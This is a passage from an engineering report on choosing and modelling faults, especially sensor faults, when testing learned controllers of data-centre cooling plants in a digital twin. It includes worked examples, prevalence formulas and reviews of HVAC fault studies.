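Each hazard still has to be translated into a fault or condition that the twin can simulate. For the J-turn tests, Chandra Shekar and colleagues asked how the manoeuvre could break a limit, which measurement would reveal it, which control decision would cause it and which condition would make that decision more likely. In the example plant, the server water exceeds its 33 °C limit when the facility water is too warm. An accurate second thermometer would reveal this. The controller would cause it by requesting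 warmer facility water, which it is more likely to do when the supply sensor reads low, so a low-reading supply sensor is the candidate fault to inject.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also point out that the car industry has separate safety standards for hardware and software faults (ISO 26262) and for systems that work as built but perform inadequately (ISO 21448). A learned controller that mishandles its first severe heatwave has no fault in the ordinary sense, so a list of broken parts would leave the heatwave out.

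### What plant records add

Hazard analysis depends on the imagination and experience of the people doing it. Maintenance logs, alarm histories and fault-detection software show what has gone wrong in real plants.

*Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest published collection of such data. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its partners gathered records for over 60,000 pieces of equipment from six suppliers of fault-detection software and one large property owner. They analysed 3,660 air-handling units, which filter, heat and cool the air for a building, and 53,865 air terminal units, which regulate the air entering one room or zone. The sources used 1,563 names for faults, which the team had to reduce to 182 before it could count the faults.

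On any given day, 40% of the air-handling units and 30% of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. The most common problem, a supply-air temperature that did not match its setpoint, affected 55% of air-handling units at some point. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *How Faulty are Commercial Buildings* describes a single office with 8 air-handling units and 175 terminal units that produced 98,234 daily fault records in a year, or about 270 a day.

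Software, rather than inspectors, reported these faults. Detection tools raise false alarms, miss real faults and use different thresholds. The study also counted a fault for the whole day even if it lasted an hour. Twelve of the 21 most common faults in air-handling units were symptoms, such as an abnormal temperature, that could have several causes. The sample isn't representative, since owners who buy detection software may run their buildings better than average. However, Crowe and colleagues visited some of the buildings and reached the preliminary conclusion that the software gave a generally accurate picture.

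For a cooling plant, the bigger limitation is that the analysis excludes chillers, pumps and cooling towers and doesn't record how large each fault was. It gives good grounds for including faults in sensors, valves and control sequences, but it doesn't give a rate for fouled exchangers or a size for sensor drift. Those have to come from the plant's own logs and calibration certificates, or from similar plants.

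### How much of the time a plant has a fault

Engineers often call faults rare, and any particular fault in any particular component usually is. A plant with many components is a different matter. If n components fail independently and each is faulty for a share p of the time, then the share of time with at least one fault somewhere is

$$P(\text{at least one fault}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

If a plant has 1,000 components that fail independently, and each is faulty 0.1% of the time, then at least one is faulty 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A twin in which every component works would therefore represent the plant only 37% of the time. At least two components are faulty at once 26% of the time.

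Real faults are not independent, because a power cut or a careless maintenance visit can cause several at once. For the same p, this clustering produces more hours with no faults and more hours with many. Most faults don't lead to violations, because the controller compensates or the weather is mild, so violations can be rare even in a plant where faults are common.

The word "rare" also mixes up how often a fault begins and how much of the time it is present. Statisticians call the first its incidence and the second its prevalence. For uncommon faults they are related by

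$$p \approx \lambda D,$$

where λ is the number of onsets per year and D is the average time, in years, from onset to repair.

Suppose a sensor starts to drift once in ten years on average, and only the yearly calibration reveals it. The drift can begin at any point between two calibrations, so it lasts half a year on average, and the fraction of time the sensor is drifting is p ≈ 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. A pump that trips twice a year fails twenty times as often, but if the operators restart it within two hours, it is out of service for a much smaller fraction of the time.

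| Fault | Onsets | Average time to repair | Share of time present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift, yearly calibration | 1 in 10 years | 6 months | 5% |
| Sensor drift, monthly check | 1 in 10 years | half a month | 0.4% |
| Pump trip, restarted by operators | 2 a year | 2 hours | 0.05% |

A plant with 50 such sensors, calibrated yearly on different dates, would have at least one drifting more than 90% of the time.

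The Berkeley data allow a rough comparison with real equipment. Crowe and colleagues report the share of units that ever had a given fault and the average share of days on which those units had it. For supply-air temperature sensor faults, both figures were at least 20%, so an average air-handling unit had a reported fault of this kind on at least 4% of days (20% × 20%). That is close to the figure for the drifting sensor in the table, though the reported faults include more than drift.

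The fault list needs both the rate at which each fault begins and how long it lasts. A pump trip is most dangerous in the first minutes, so its onset rate determines how often the plant is exposed to that danger. A drifting sensor may do no harm for months until a hot day, and the chance of the two coinciding depends on how long the drift lasts.

### Screening by injection

The next step is to run the controller in the twin, inject each candidate fault at its largest credible size, and compare the plant's true state with its limits. A fault stays on the list if it causes a violation or hides one.

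Faults that only hide violations are easy to overlook. Suppose the supply sensor in the example plant freezes at 31 °C. This has no effect at a steady load, because the true temperature is also 31 °C. If the exchanger then loses half its UA, the true supply temperature rises to 28.5 + 1,000/200 = 33.5 °C, and neither the controller nor the alarm responds. A screen based only on sensor readings would pass this case.

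The largest credible size of a fault is the largest it could reach before something stopped it, such as a physical limit, a scheduled check or the software's test for impossible readings. If past calibrations found sensor errors of up to 3 K, then 3 K is a reasonable choice. This first run should include the hottest weather and the highest load in the operating envelope.

A smaller fault can do more harm than a larger one. If the software rejects any reading that jumps by more than 4 K, a sudden 5 K error triggers the fallback controller, but a 3 K error passes the check. Smaller faults are therefore worth testing too. *A Simulation Based Approach to Impact Assessment of Physical Faults* (2018) injected two sensor biases and a stuck cooling valve, each at several intensities. Chandra Shekar and colleagues designed a search that starts at the extremes of each parameter, where physical failures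 tend to occur, and then tests the middle for failures that the extremes don't reveal. Duration matters as well. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) tested a learned controller with both independent random errors at single steps and continuous faults.

A fault can be harmless in one operating mode and serious in another. Yang, Lin and Zhang simulated 27 scenarios covering nine types of fault in *Fault impact analysis and prioritization for chilled water plants*. Their plant had chillers and a water-side economiser, which cools the water without the chillers when it is cold outside. A chilled-water supply sensor that read 2 °C high had a negligible effect on energy use when the economiser ran alone, but a substantial effect when it ran with the chillers. A supply-air sensor that read low had severe safety effects in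 both modes. The most extreme faults led to as many as 8,115 unsafe hours over a full year, or 93% of the time.

Each safety limit also needs its own check. *A scalable framework for impact analysis of faults on indoor CO2* (Tian, Bie and colleagues, 2026) found that faults holding an outdoor-air damper too far open reduced indoor carbon dioxide, while too little airflow to a room raised it. In the example plant, a supply sensor that reads 3 K high makes the controller cool the water to 28 °C. This is safely below the 33 °C limit, but it could break a minimum temperature limit set to prevent condensation on cold pipes.

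Engineers should choose the criterion for including a fault before they see the results. In *An Innovative Fault Impact Analysis Framework for Enhancing Building Operations*, Li and O'Neill rank faults by their energy and comfort penalties and how often they occur. This ranking helps managers decide which repairs to pay for. It is less suitable for a safety test, because a severe but uncommon fault could rank below a common one that only wastes electricity.

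Finally, some faults and extreme conditions are safe separately but cause a violation when they occur together. Suppose that in a heatwave the facility loop can't deliver water colder than 29.5 °C. With a clean exchanger, the servers receive water at 32 °C, which is within the limit. In mild weather, an exchanger fouled to 250 kW/K is also safe, because the controller can set the facility water to 27 °C. With both at once, the supply temperature is 29.5 + 1,000/250 = 33.5 °C, which exceeds the limit, so simulating each condition separately would miss the violation.

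Zhong, Calautit and Wu (2022) say that multiple faults in one system are common in practice and recommend analysing faults both singly and in combination. The effects of combined faults can be hard to guess. In *Fault Injection with Multiple Fault Patterns for Experimental Evaluation of Demand-Controlled Ventilation* (2022), researchers at the University of Siegen combined a carbon dioxide sensor that read high with a heater that stuck intermittently. The false reading kept the damper open, which let in cold air, and energy use rose by about 73%. When they combined a temperature sensor stuck at 35 °C with a faulty damper, the heater stayed off, so energy use fell by about 67% but the room got cold.

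Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical, since 30 faults form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A sensible minimum is to test each fault with the worst weather and load, and with any other fault that disables whatever would normally contain it. Colder water and an accurate supply sensor normally contain the effects of fouling, so the tests for fouling should combine it with a heatwave, a failed chiller and a sensor that reads low.

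### Screening again for the learned controller

An operator can't assume that faults which caused no trouble under the old rule-based controller will be harmless under a learned one, because a fault's effect depends on what the controller reads and how it responds. Lu, Fu and colleagues, in *A holistic fault impact analysis of the high-performance sequences of operation*, tested an advanced set of rules in a simulated office building and found that they coped well with about 90% of the fault scenarios. That result is specific to those rules and that building, and is weak evidence of how a neural network would handle the same faults.

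Learned controllers often read more sensors than the rules they replace, so more sensor faults can affect them. *Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings* (2021) simulates a six-room building in which the atrium's sensor fails. The failure degraded control only in the atrium when each room had its own simple controller, but it significantly degraded control in the other rooms too when one predictive controller managed all six. The predictive controller wasn't learned, but a learned controller that reads sensors across the whole plant is vulnerable in the same way.

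The return sensor in the example plant shows how this can produce a new violation. Suppose the old controller uses only the supply sensor, so an error in the return reading has no effect. The learned controller estimates the load from the difference between the two temperatures and uses that estimate to set the facility water temperature. If the return sensor reads 3 K low, the controller estimates a load of 700 kW instead of 1,000 kW and sets the facility water 1.75 K below the supply target, when it needs to be 2.5 K below. The supply water is then 0.75 K too warm. This does no harm with a target of 31 °C, but if the controller has learned to save energy by using a target of 32.5 °C, the supply water reaches 33.25 °C. The alarm would sound, since the supply sensor still works, but under the old controller the same fault would not have warmed the supply water.

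Learned controllers may also change how long the plant spends in each mode. In a plant like the one Yang and colleagues simulated, a controller that runs the chillers and economiser together more often would make an otherwise harmless sensor bias expensive.

Many faults will also pass the second screen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a learned controller maintained comfort in simulated buildings whose insulation was worse than in training. Poor insulation resembles mild fouling because the readings stay correct and the usual response still works. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) set thresholds for a material effect in advance, and none of 48 combinations of controller and sensor problem crossed them. But those controllers switched ventilation up or down at a single threshold, and Saad Saoud warns that more complex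 ones may react more strongly.

Retraining creates a new controller, so the screen has to be repeated each time. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, which would rule out screening by hand. An automated screen can be fast if the twin is simple. Saad Saoud's full set of experiments, covering hundreds of simulated months in a 20-zone building, took under three minutes, though a detailed model of a cooling plant would take longer.

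### The minimum list

The table lists the minimum set of faults and extreme conditions for a cooling plant twin. The letters refer to the control-loop equations, where h represents the sensors, f the plant's response and w the outside inputs.

| Class | Example | Route to the controller | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Supply sensor reads 3 K low | Wrong observation (h) | Overheats the servers and silences the alarm |
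| Actuators | Facility-water mixing valve sticks | Commands have little or no effect (f) | The controller can't make the water colder |
| Gradual degradation | Exchanger fouls from 400 to 250 kW/K | The same action cools less (f) | Uses up spare capacity unnoticed |
| Sudden equipment loss | Facility pump trips | Cooling drops at once (f) | Leaves little time to respond |
| Communication and control software | Network repeats an old reading, or a program alters a setpoint | Late observation (h) or changed command (f) | Every component can pass inspection while the loop fails |
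| Operator and maintenance errors | Technician leaves a bypass valve open | Changed plant (f), sensors (h) or limits | Often follows a repair, when people expect a healthy plant |
| Extreme weather and load | Heatwave at full server load | Outside inputs (w) | Removes spare capacity with nothing broken |
| Combinations | Fouled exchanger in a heatwave | Several routes at once | Each part passes alone |

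Software and human errors are the faults a purely physical model is most likely to omit. *Inverse model-based detection of programming logic faults* reports two software errors in a real 41-zone system in Ottawa, where faulty programs for resetting air temperature and pressure significantly increased fan electricity and heating energy use. Such mistakes are common when people interpret the design, turn it into code and later make ad hoc changes. In the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, some limits depended on values the facility manager chose, and the limits occasionally conflicted, leaving no permissible action.

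The list should also include correct repairs. In one of those trials, the chillers' sensors read high, and the controller had learned to compensate by setting the chillers 2 °F above the limit. If a technician had recalibrated the sensors to match the one on the shared pipe, the same setpoint would have delivered water 2 °F too warm until the controller adapted.

Each plant needs its own entries under the eight class headings. An entry should state the fault's largest credible size, its onset rate, how long it usually lasts and which limits it could breach. The engineers write the equations that reproduce the fault in the twin later, once they know they need them.

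### Leaving a fault out

An engineer can justify leaving a fault out on one of these grounds:

- The fault cannot occur in this plant. A plant with a single pump, for example, has no parallel pump to drive water backwards through it.
- The fault passed the screen at every credible size, in every operating mode and in the combinations described above, under the controller that is up for approval.
- The fault is present for so little time that it fits within a stated allowance.

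The allowance follows from the formula for the plant's violation rate. An omitted fault adds p(c)v(c), and v(c) can't exceed 1, so all the omitted faults together add at most the sum of their p(c). Suppose the operator accepts violations in 0.1% of hours, about nine hours a year, and reserves a tenth of that for omitted faults. These faults may then be present for at most 0.01% of the time in total, or just under an hour a year. The sensor drift that starts once in ten years is present 500 times longer than that. The limit applies to the sum because twenty faults, each present 0.001% of the time, would total 0.02%, twice the allowance.

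This argument needs a defensible estimate of p(c), and a fault's absence from the maintenance log doesn't provide one if nobody was looking for that fault. The argument is also based on hours, not damage, so it is a poor reason to omit a fault that could injure someone or destroy the plant in minutes.

Engineers should not omit a fault because it is hard to model. If a fault matters but they can't reproduce it, it should stay on the list, marked as unmodelled, and the operator should protect against it by other means or narrow the operating envelope.

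Each omission needs a written reason that a later engineer can check. For the supply sensor that reads high, the entry might be: "We injected errors of 1, 2 and 3 K across the operating envelope, using controller version 4 and twin version 12. The lowest supply temperature was 28 °C, and the supply never exceeded the 33 °C maximum, either with this fault alone or in combination with the listed faults. The test needs repeating after retraining, after any change to the twin, or if the plant is given a minimum temperature limit."

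## Modelling sensor failures

A sensor fault at first changes only the reading, so a twin has to store the true temperature and the reported temperature separately. Many simulations store only one value, so the controller reads the true temperature and there is no separate reading to which an error could be added. Huang, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Deployment in the Performance of ASHRAE Guideline 36*, point out that most simulation studies of that guideline, a standard set of ventilation control rules, assume error-free measurements.

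### The sensor layer

The solution is a sensor layer, a piece of software between the simulated plant and the controller. One step of the simulation then runs as follows:

1. The twin calculates the true state of the plant.
2. The sensor layer turns each true value into a reading and adds any fault that is switched on.
3. The controller receives the readings, and nothing else, and chooses an action.
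4. The twin applies the action to the true state.
5. A separate check compares the true state with the safety limits and records any violation.

Anything that would use the sensor in the real plant has to use the corrupted reading in the twin. That includes the alarm, the fallback controller and any program that estimates unmeasured temperatures. Only the violation check may use the true state.

Huang and colleagues did this with a calibrated model of a test building at Oak Ridge. The model sent the control program a room temperature that was correct, 1 °C too high or 1 °C too low, and the researchers tested each reading with both good and poor local control. The energy savings credited to the control program ranged from 14% to 36% across the six cases. Sensors that read high lowered total energy use, because the system overcooled the rooms and used less energy to reheat the air.

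A plant may also have several sensors for nearly the same quantity, and the twin has to connect each device to the sensor it actually uses. In a house trial described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the learned controller read the return air temperature, while the thermostat that switched the equipment used its own coarser sensor and often stopped the equipment early. So energy use was below the policy's predictions, and the learning algorithm trained on misleading data, although neither sensor was broken.

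An injected fault may not reach the sensor readings, so this is worth checking before a test. In *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, Chahine and Noura (2026) used a public set of simulated faults from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and found that four files labelled as outdoor-sensor faults were copies of the fault-free run. A controller could pass a test on those files without being able to handle an outdoor-sensor fault.

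### An equation for each fault

Let x(t) be the true value at time t, o(t) the sensor's reading, and η(t) the ordinary measurement noise, which has zero mean. A healthy sensor gives o(t) = x(t) + η(t). The common faults change this equation in different ways.

| Fault | Reading | Example for the supply sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x(t) + b + η(t) | Always 1.5 K low (b = −1.5 K) |
| Gain error | g·x(t) + η(t) | At g = 0.95, 31 °C reads as 29.45 °C |
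| Drift | x(t) + d(t) + η(t) | The error d(t) grows from week to week |
| Excess noise | x(t) + k·η(t), with k > 1 | Readings scatter by 1 K instead of 0.1 K |
| Stuck value | c | 26 °C whatever the water does |
| Dropout | No value arrives | The network loses the message |
| Delay | x(t − m) + η(t − m) | The reading is m steps old |
| Out-of-range reading | A value the water cannot have | −50 °C after a short circuit |

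Kiamanesh (2023), in *Fault Diagnosis Services and Realistic Fault Models for HVAC Systems*, covers several of these with one formula:

$$o(t) = \alpha + \beta\,x(t) + \eta(t).$$

If a sensor reads α + βx when the true value is x, a bias has β = 1, a gain error has α = 0, and a stuck sensor has β = 0. The formula also covers some mistakes that combine a bias with a gain error, such as mismatched temperature units. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the safety limits. If a program treats a Fahrenheit reading as Celsius, then β = 1.8 and α = 32, and water at 31 °C appears to be at 87.8 °C.

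Kiamanesh's formula for a stuck sensor includes noise, although the accompanying definition says that the signal does not vary. Engineers should simulate both versions, because software that checks for unchanging readings will detect a constant 26 °C but may miss a reading that fluctuates around 26 °C by a tenth of a degree.

Drift needs a second equation for the error d(t). The usual choices are a ramp, which grows by a fixed amount r per day from the day τ when the drift starts, and a random walk, which adds a random step ξ(t) each day:

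$$d(t) = r\,(t-\tau) \qquad\text{or}\qquad d(t) = d(t-1) + \xi(t).$$

Ramp and random-walk models of sensor drift can produce very different errors. A ramp of −0.01 K a day makes the sensor read 2 K low after 200 days. A random walk with a typical daily step of 0.01 K has a typical error of 0.01 × √200, or 0.14 K, by then, because most of its steps cancel. Calibration records can help decide between the two models. If repeated calibrations find errors in the same direction, a ramp is the better model.

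Excess noise can affect the plant even if it averages out over time, because the controller acts on each individual reading. Suppose the example plant settles within each five-minute step, and the controller again corrects half of the apparent error every time. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 K then makes the true supply temperature vary with a standard deviation of 0.58 K. With a target of 31 °C, the temperature will exceed 33 °C in about 0.03% of steps, or roughly once a fortnight.

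The effect of a dropout depends on how the software handles the gap. Luo and colleagues filled short gaps with an earlier measurement from a configurable look-back period, which turns a dropout into a temporarily stuck value. Saad Saoud's simulated controllers kept their previous action, except for one that could estimate demand from the number of people in the room. Recording the gap as zero is the worst choice, because the supply water would then appear to be at 0 °C and the controller would request much warmer facility water.

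Programs also differ in how they handle out-of-range readings. Some reject them, while others clip them to the nearest permitted value. If the permitted range is 10 °C to 50 °C, clipping turns an impossible −50 °C into a believable 10 °C. So the twin has to include both the fault and the plant's real input-handling code, or a faithful copy of that code.

A delayed reading causes little error at a steady load, because the water temperature hardly changes. But when the water is warming by 0.01 K per second, a reading that is five minutes old is 3 K too low.

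### When the fault starts and how long it lasts

The equations describe a sensor that is already faulty. To switch the fault on and off, the sensor layer uses a variable z(t) that is 0 while the sensor is healthy and 1 while it is faulty:

$$o(t) = \bigl(1-z(t)\bigr)\,o_{\text{healthy}}(t) + z(t)\,o_{\text{faulty}}(t).$$

For a dropout, z(t) = 1 means that no value arrives. Kiamanesh distinguishes permanent faults, which last for the rest of the run; transient faults, which occur once and clear; and intermittent faults, which return at irregular intervals. Each injected fault has a location, type, size, start time, duration, number of repetitions and time between repetitions.

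A simple way to generate an intermittent fault is to give a healthy sensor a probability a of failing at each step and a faulty one a probability b of recovering. Faults then last 1/b steps on average, and the sensor is faulty for a fraction a/(a + b) of the time. With five-minute steps, a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, faults last 50 minutes on average, and the sensor is faulty about 1% of the time.

Predicting the harm from a 1% fault rate also requires knowing how long each fault lasts. Over a 30-day month, 1% could mean one seven-hour fault or 86 separate bad readings. The controller may ignore an isolated bad reading but overheat the servers during a seven-hour fault. Good data on timing are scarce. Kiamanesh found no reliable timing model for intermittent sensor faults in HVAC systems and therefore simulated intermittent faults only in actuators. Until such data are available, testing a wide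 range of fault durations is safer than assuming one distribution.

Start times should vary too, because a bias that appears on a quiet night may have no effect until the next afternoon. The model should also allow slow faults to start before the episode. If every episode lasts one day and begins with a freshly calibrated sensor, drift never has time to matter, however many episodes the engineers run. They can avoid this by choosing a random sensor age at the start of each episode and applying the corresponding drift.

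### Worked case: a supply sensor that reads 1.5 K low

If the supply sensor in the example plant reads 1.5 K low, the true supply temperature settles at 32.5 °C while the display still shows 31 °C. The facility water enters at 30 °C instead of 28.5 °C, and the water returns from the servers at 42.5 °C instead of 41 °C. No limit has been violated yet, but only 0.5 K of the 2 K margin remains.

The bias also affects the alarm, which is set to sound when the reading passes 33 °C and now sounds only when the true temperature passes 34.5 °C. In the earlier example, a fouled exchanger in a heatwave brings the supply water to 33.5 °C. An accurate sensor would trigger the alarm, but the biased one reads 32 °C, so the operators don't learn of a violation that may last all afternoon.

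The bias only hides this violation, because the facility loop is already delivering the coldest water it can. The test should therefore record the sensor reading and the alarm along with the true temperature.

### Worked case: a supply sensor stuck at a low value

The controller eventually settles when a reading is biased, because the reading still moves with the water, but when a reading is stuck, the controller keeps correcting an error that does not exist.

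Suppose the supply sensor sticks at 26 °C and no software check rejects the sudden jump. The water then appears 5 K too cold, and the controller corrects half of that error by raising the facility water from 28.5 °C to 31 °C. With its flows unchanged, the exchanger transfers 80 kW per kelvin of temperature difference between the two incoming streams. That difference shrinks from 12.5 K to 10 K, so cooling falls from 1,000 kW to 800 kW, or 80% of the load.

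The missing 200 kW warms the server loop. Let the loop contain a well-mixed buffer tank between the exchanger and the servers, with a thermal mass of 20 MJ/K, equal to nearly 5 cubic metres of water. Then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1{,}000\ \text{kW} - 800\ \text{kW}}{20{,}000\ \text{kJ/K}} = 0.01\ \text{K/s}.$$

The water warms by 2 K in 200 seconds and reaches the 33 °C limit. A controller that acts every five minutes makes its next decision 100 seconds too late.

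This calculation assumes that the shortage stays at 200 kW, as it would if a fast local control loop used the same stuck sensor and kept warming the facility water. If the facility water instead stays at 31 °C, the exchanger removes more heat as the server loop warms up, and the supply reaches 32.75 °C after five minutes. But the sensor still reads 26 °C, so the controller raises the facility water temperature by another 2.5 K, and the supply passes the limit about 20 seconds later.

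Luo and colleagues used five-minute steps in 2022, and *From Data to Valves* (2026), which describes a learned valve controller for heating and cooling units, still uses them. In the faster version of the example, a second, accurate sensor would help little if the controller read it only every five minutes.

The twin has to use much shorter steps than the controller and record the highest temperature within each control step. If the sensor recovers and the water cools before the five-minute mark, a twin that stores only five-minute values will miss the violation. Even one-minute steps can be too long. Huang and colleagues used them because their simulator allowed nothing shorter, and they warn that the steps may have created artificial oscillations in the control. They recommend treating their peak-power results as qualitative only.

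### How feedback hides the fault

Feedback soon brings the biased supply reading back to 31 °C, as in the earlier example of a 1 K error. If the error grows slowly enough, the reading never visibly departs from 31 °C, so an engineer looking for the 1.5 K bias has to look for signs of it elsewhere in the plant.

Chahine and Noura cite a simulation in which researchers added 2 °C to a room temperature reading, and the abnormal signal appeared in the position of the cooling valve. In the example plant, the abnormal signal is the temperature of the facility water, which enters at 30 °C. A healthy plant also uses 30 °C water when the load is 400 kW, so this temperature is abnormal only in combination with a load of 1,000 kW.

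Another fault can hide even this clue. If the exchanger has fouled to 250 kW/K, the server water has to be 4 K warmer than the facility water instead of 2.5 K. With the same 1.5 K sensor bias, the facility water enters at 32.5 − 4 = 28.5 °C and leaves at 38.5 °C, both as in the healthy plant. Only the thermometer on the return pipe gives an abnormal reading, 42.5 °C.

An obvious way to detect a faulty sensor is to compare it with the others. Chahine and Noura trained a model to predict each temperature from the other readings and treated a large prediction error as a sign of a fault. They scored the method by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of faulty from healthy data gives 1. For the smallest bias in an air-handling unit, 2 °C, the AUC was 0.9992, and the biased sensor ranked first or second among the possibly faulty sensors. On sensor biases in a fan coil unit, the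 method reached 1, while an older statistical method scored 0.63 to 0.90.

These results are excellent, but the data came from simulators, and the model learned from records known to be fault-free. Operators can rarely be sure that a plant's own records are fault-free. The normal relationships between sensors also depend on how the controller runs the plant, so the models would probably need new training data after a learned controller takes over.

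### Redundant sensors and shared errors

The traditional defence is to install more sensors. With three thermometers on the supply pipe, the controller can use the middle reading, so a single bad sensor has little effect. Mattera, Quevedo and colleagues (2018), in *A Method for Fault Detection and Diagnostics in Ventilation Units*, call this effective but note the extra cost and space. They instead propose virtual sensors, which calculate a quantity from other readings and the physical relations between them. Virtual sensors still need enough healthy sensors to calculate from, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues observe that predicting a faulty reading from fault-free ones requires redundant sensing.

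Voting works well when sensors fail independently. Suppose each thermometer is badly wrong 5% of the time, as with the yearly calibrations in the previous section. At least two of three are wrong together for a share of the time equal to

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.7\%,\qquad p = 0.05 .$$

Now suppose that a tenth of the faults are what reliability engineers call common-cause failures, which affect all the thermometers at once. These alone are present 0.5% of the time, and they raise the share of time that most of the thermometers are faulty to about 1.1%. Using five thermometers lowers that share to 0.6%, but adding more can't lower it below 0.5%.

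Shared calibration can easily make redundant sensors fail together. If a technician adjusts all three sensors to a reference thermometer that reads 1.5 K low, they will all read 1.5 K low and still agree. If the technician adjusts only two, the voted reading is still wrong because those two outvote the correct one. Three sensors on one cable or input card can also freeze together, and the controller then receives three matching values.

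The table shows how far a shared error can spread in the example plant. Every column uses the true temperatures from the first worked case, and the sensors named in its heading read 1.5 K low.

| | True value | Supply sensor only | Both server-side sensors | All four sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply to servers | 32.5 °C | 31 °C | 31 °C | 31 °C |
| Return from servers | 42.5 °C | 42.5 °C | 41 °C | 41 °C |
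| Facility water in | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C | 28.5 °C |
| Facility water out | 40 °C | 40 °C | 40 °C | 38.5 °C |
| Remaining clue | | Load appears to be 1,150 kW | Exchanger appears to have a UA of 1,000 kW/K | None |

If one sensor is biased, the load calculated from the 11.5 K difference across the servers doesn't match the power meter. If both server-side sensors share the error, it cancels out and the load matches. The streams on the two sides of the exchanger then appear to be only 1 K apart, which would require an exchanger two and a half times as good as a clean one. If all four sensors share the error, every reading matches the healthy plant. Voting and virtual sensors both fail in this case, and only a measurement from outside the group, such as the servers' chip temperatures, could reveal the error.

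To reproduce this, the sensor layer gives sensor i an individual error b_i and an error c that it shares with its group:

$$o_i(t) = x_i(t) + b_i(t) + c(t) + \eta_i(t).$$

The twin should model shared errors in groups of sensors that, according to the plant's documents, are calibrated against the same reference, share a cable or power supply, or pass through the same conversion software. A twin that draws every sensor's error independently will overstate how well voting between sensors works.

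There is little published evidence on shared sensor faults in cooling plants. The nearest real example comes from Luo and colleagues, who compared each chiller's outlet sensor with the sensor on the common supply pipe at times when only that chiller was running. The two readings should have agreed but often didn't, and at one point the chillers' sensors jumped relative to the common one because someone had recalibrated them. Such a comparison doesn't show which sensor is at fault. Even two perfect sensors may differ slightly, because they sit at different points in the plant.

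### The August 2026 stress test

The most careful recent test of whether sensor faults are dangerous found almost no effect, although the evidence above suggests they should be. Saad Saoud simulated 20 zones in four buildings for 30 days, in 15-minute steps. People breathed out carbon dioxide, and a controller raised the ventilation by 80% whenever the reading reached 1,000 parts per million. The readings contained noise, random-walk drift and gaps.

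Saad Saoud compared each controller with an "oracle" that applied the same 1,000 ppm rule to the true concentration. Both acted on information one step old. Each pair of runs used the same occupants, weather, disturbances and sensor errors, so any difference in the results came from the controllers' decisions. The study ran 100 pairs for normal sensing and 50 for each level of drift or missing data.

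| Condition | Decisions that differed from the oracle's | Change in time above 1,000 ppm | Loss of comfort (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sensing | 2.6% | −0.01 percentage points | 0.001 |
| 20% of readings missing | 3.9% | −0.03 percentage points | 0.03 |
| Drift at eight times the normal level | 7.0% | −0.20 percentage points | 0.08 |

Energy use rose by only 0.3% at the highest drift. Combining four times the normal drift with 20% missing readings changed 5.3% of decisions but again had little effect on the outcomes. A harder environment, with 25% more people and outdoor air 5 °C warmer, increased the time above 1,000 ppm for both controllers, but their performance remained similar.

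Attempts to clean up the readings made the decisions worse. One controller used the median of the last three valid readings. Under normal sensing, it disagreed with the oracle 6.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the controller using raw readings. The filter effectively delayed the readings by about half an hour, so the controller responded late whenever the concentration crossed the threshold.

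Saad Saoud gives three reasons why the wrong decisions did so little damage. Needless and missed boosts in ventilation roughly balanced each other. The air responded slowly, with a time constant of 45 minutes, which smoothed out brief mistakes. Many of the disagreements also occurred close to the threshold, where either decision is reasonable.

None of these reasons applies to the example plant with a biased supply sensor. A threshold controller makes a different decision only when the error moves the reading across the threshold, but a controller that tracks a setpoint always passes the whole error into the true temperature. With a target of 31 °C and a limit of 33 °C, a sensor that reads 1.9 K low causes no violations, while one that reads 2.1 K low causes a permanent violation. The example plant is also faster, with a time constant of about four minutes, so a single wrong decision can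 use up most of the margin.

The test also used a mild kind of drift. It was as likely to go up as down, so errors in different zones and runs tended to cancel in the averages, and a sensor reading far too low in a single zone would barely affect them. Saad Saoud did not test a persistent bias and names it as an important next experiment, since it may do more damage.

The outcome measure would not suit a safety test either. Even the oracle's zones spent 41% of the time above 1,000 ppm, compared with 48% with no control. A change of 0.2 percentage points is negligible there, but it would triple the violation rate in a cooling plant that may violate its limit only 0.1% of the time. The simulation was not calibrated to any real building, and Saad Saoud presents it as a contribution to method. The method is worth borrowing because it separates true values from readings, pairs the runs, and reports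 decisions and physical outcomes side by side.

### Controllers designed for faulty sensors

*Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) describes an early example of a learned controller designed to tolerate sensor faults. One neural network predicted the current room temperature from past readings and actions, another selected either this prediction or the raw reading, and a reinforcement-learning controller acted on the selected value. The predictor was trained on eight days of data, with some readings replaced by random temperatures. Its predictions were better when a few readings were replaced than when none or many were.

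It significantly reduced temperature violations in simulation, but the training faults were easy to handle. When a single reading is replaced at random, the readings around it are still correct and the predictor can rely on them. After months of drift, all the recent readings are wrong by about the same amount, so a prediction based on them is likely to have the same error.

Later work has mostly tried to find or correct the error before the controller acts on it. *Study on Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Central Air-Conditioning Systems Using Bayesian Inference* reviews virtual calibration, which estimates a sensor's error from the other measurements and subtracts it. It credits one such method with eliminating sensor errors completely. Chahine and Noura more cautiously report that what appears to be the same method reduced a 2 °C bias to an error within 0.2 °C in simulation. That would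 be ample for the example plant if it held up in practice. *A Multi-Gradient-Descent-Integrated Physics-Informed Autoencoder for Sensor Fault Detection in Data Center Chillers* builds physical laws into a neural network that looks for faulty chiller sensors. All these methods still depend on some readings being right, so a calibration error shared by several sensors is hard for them to handle.

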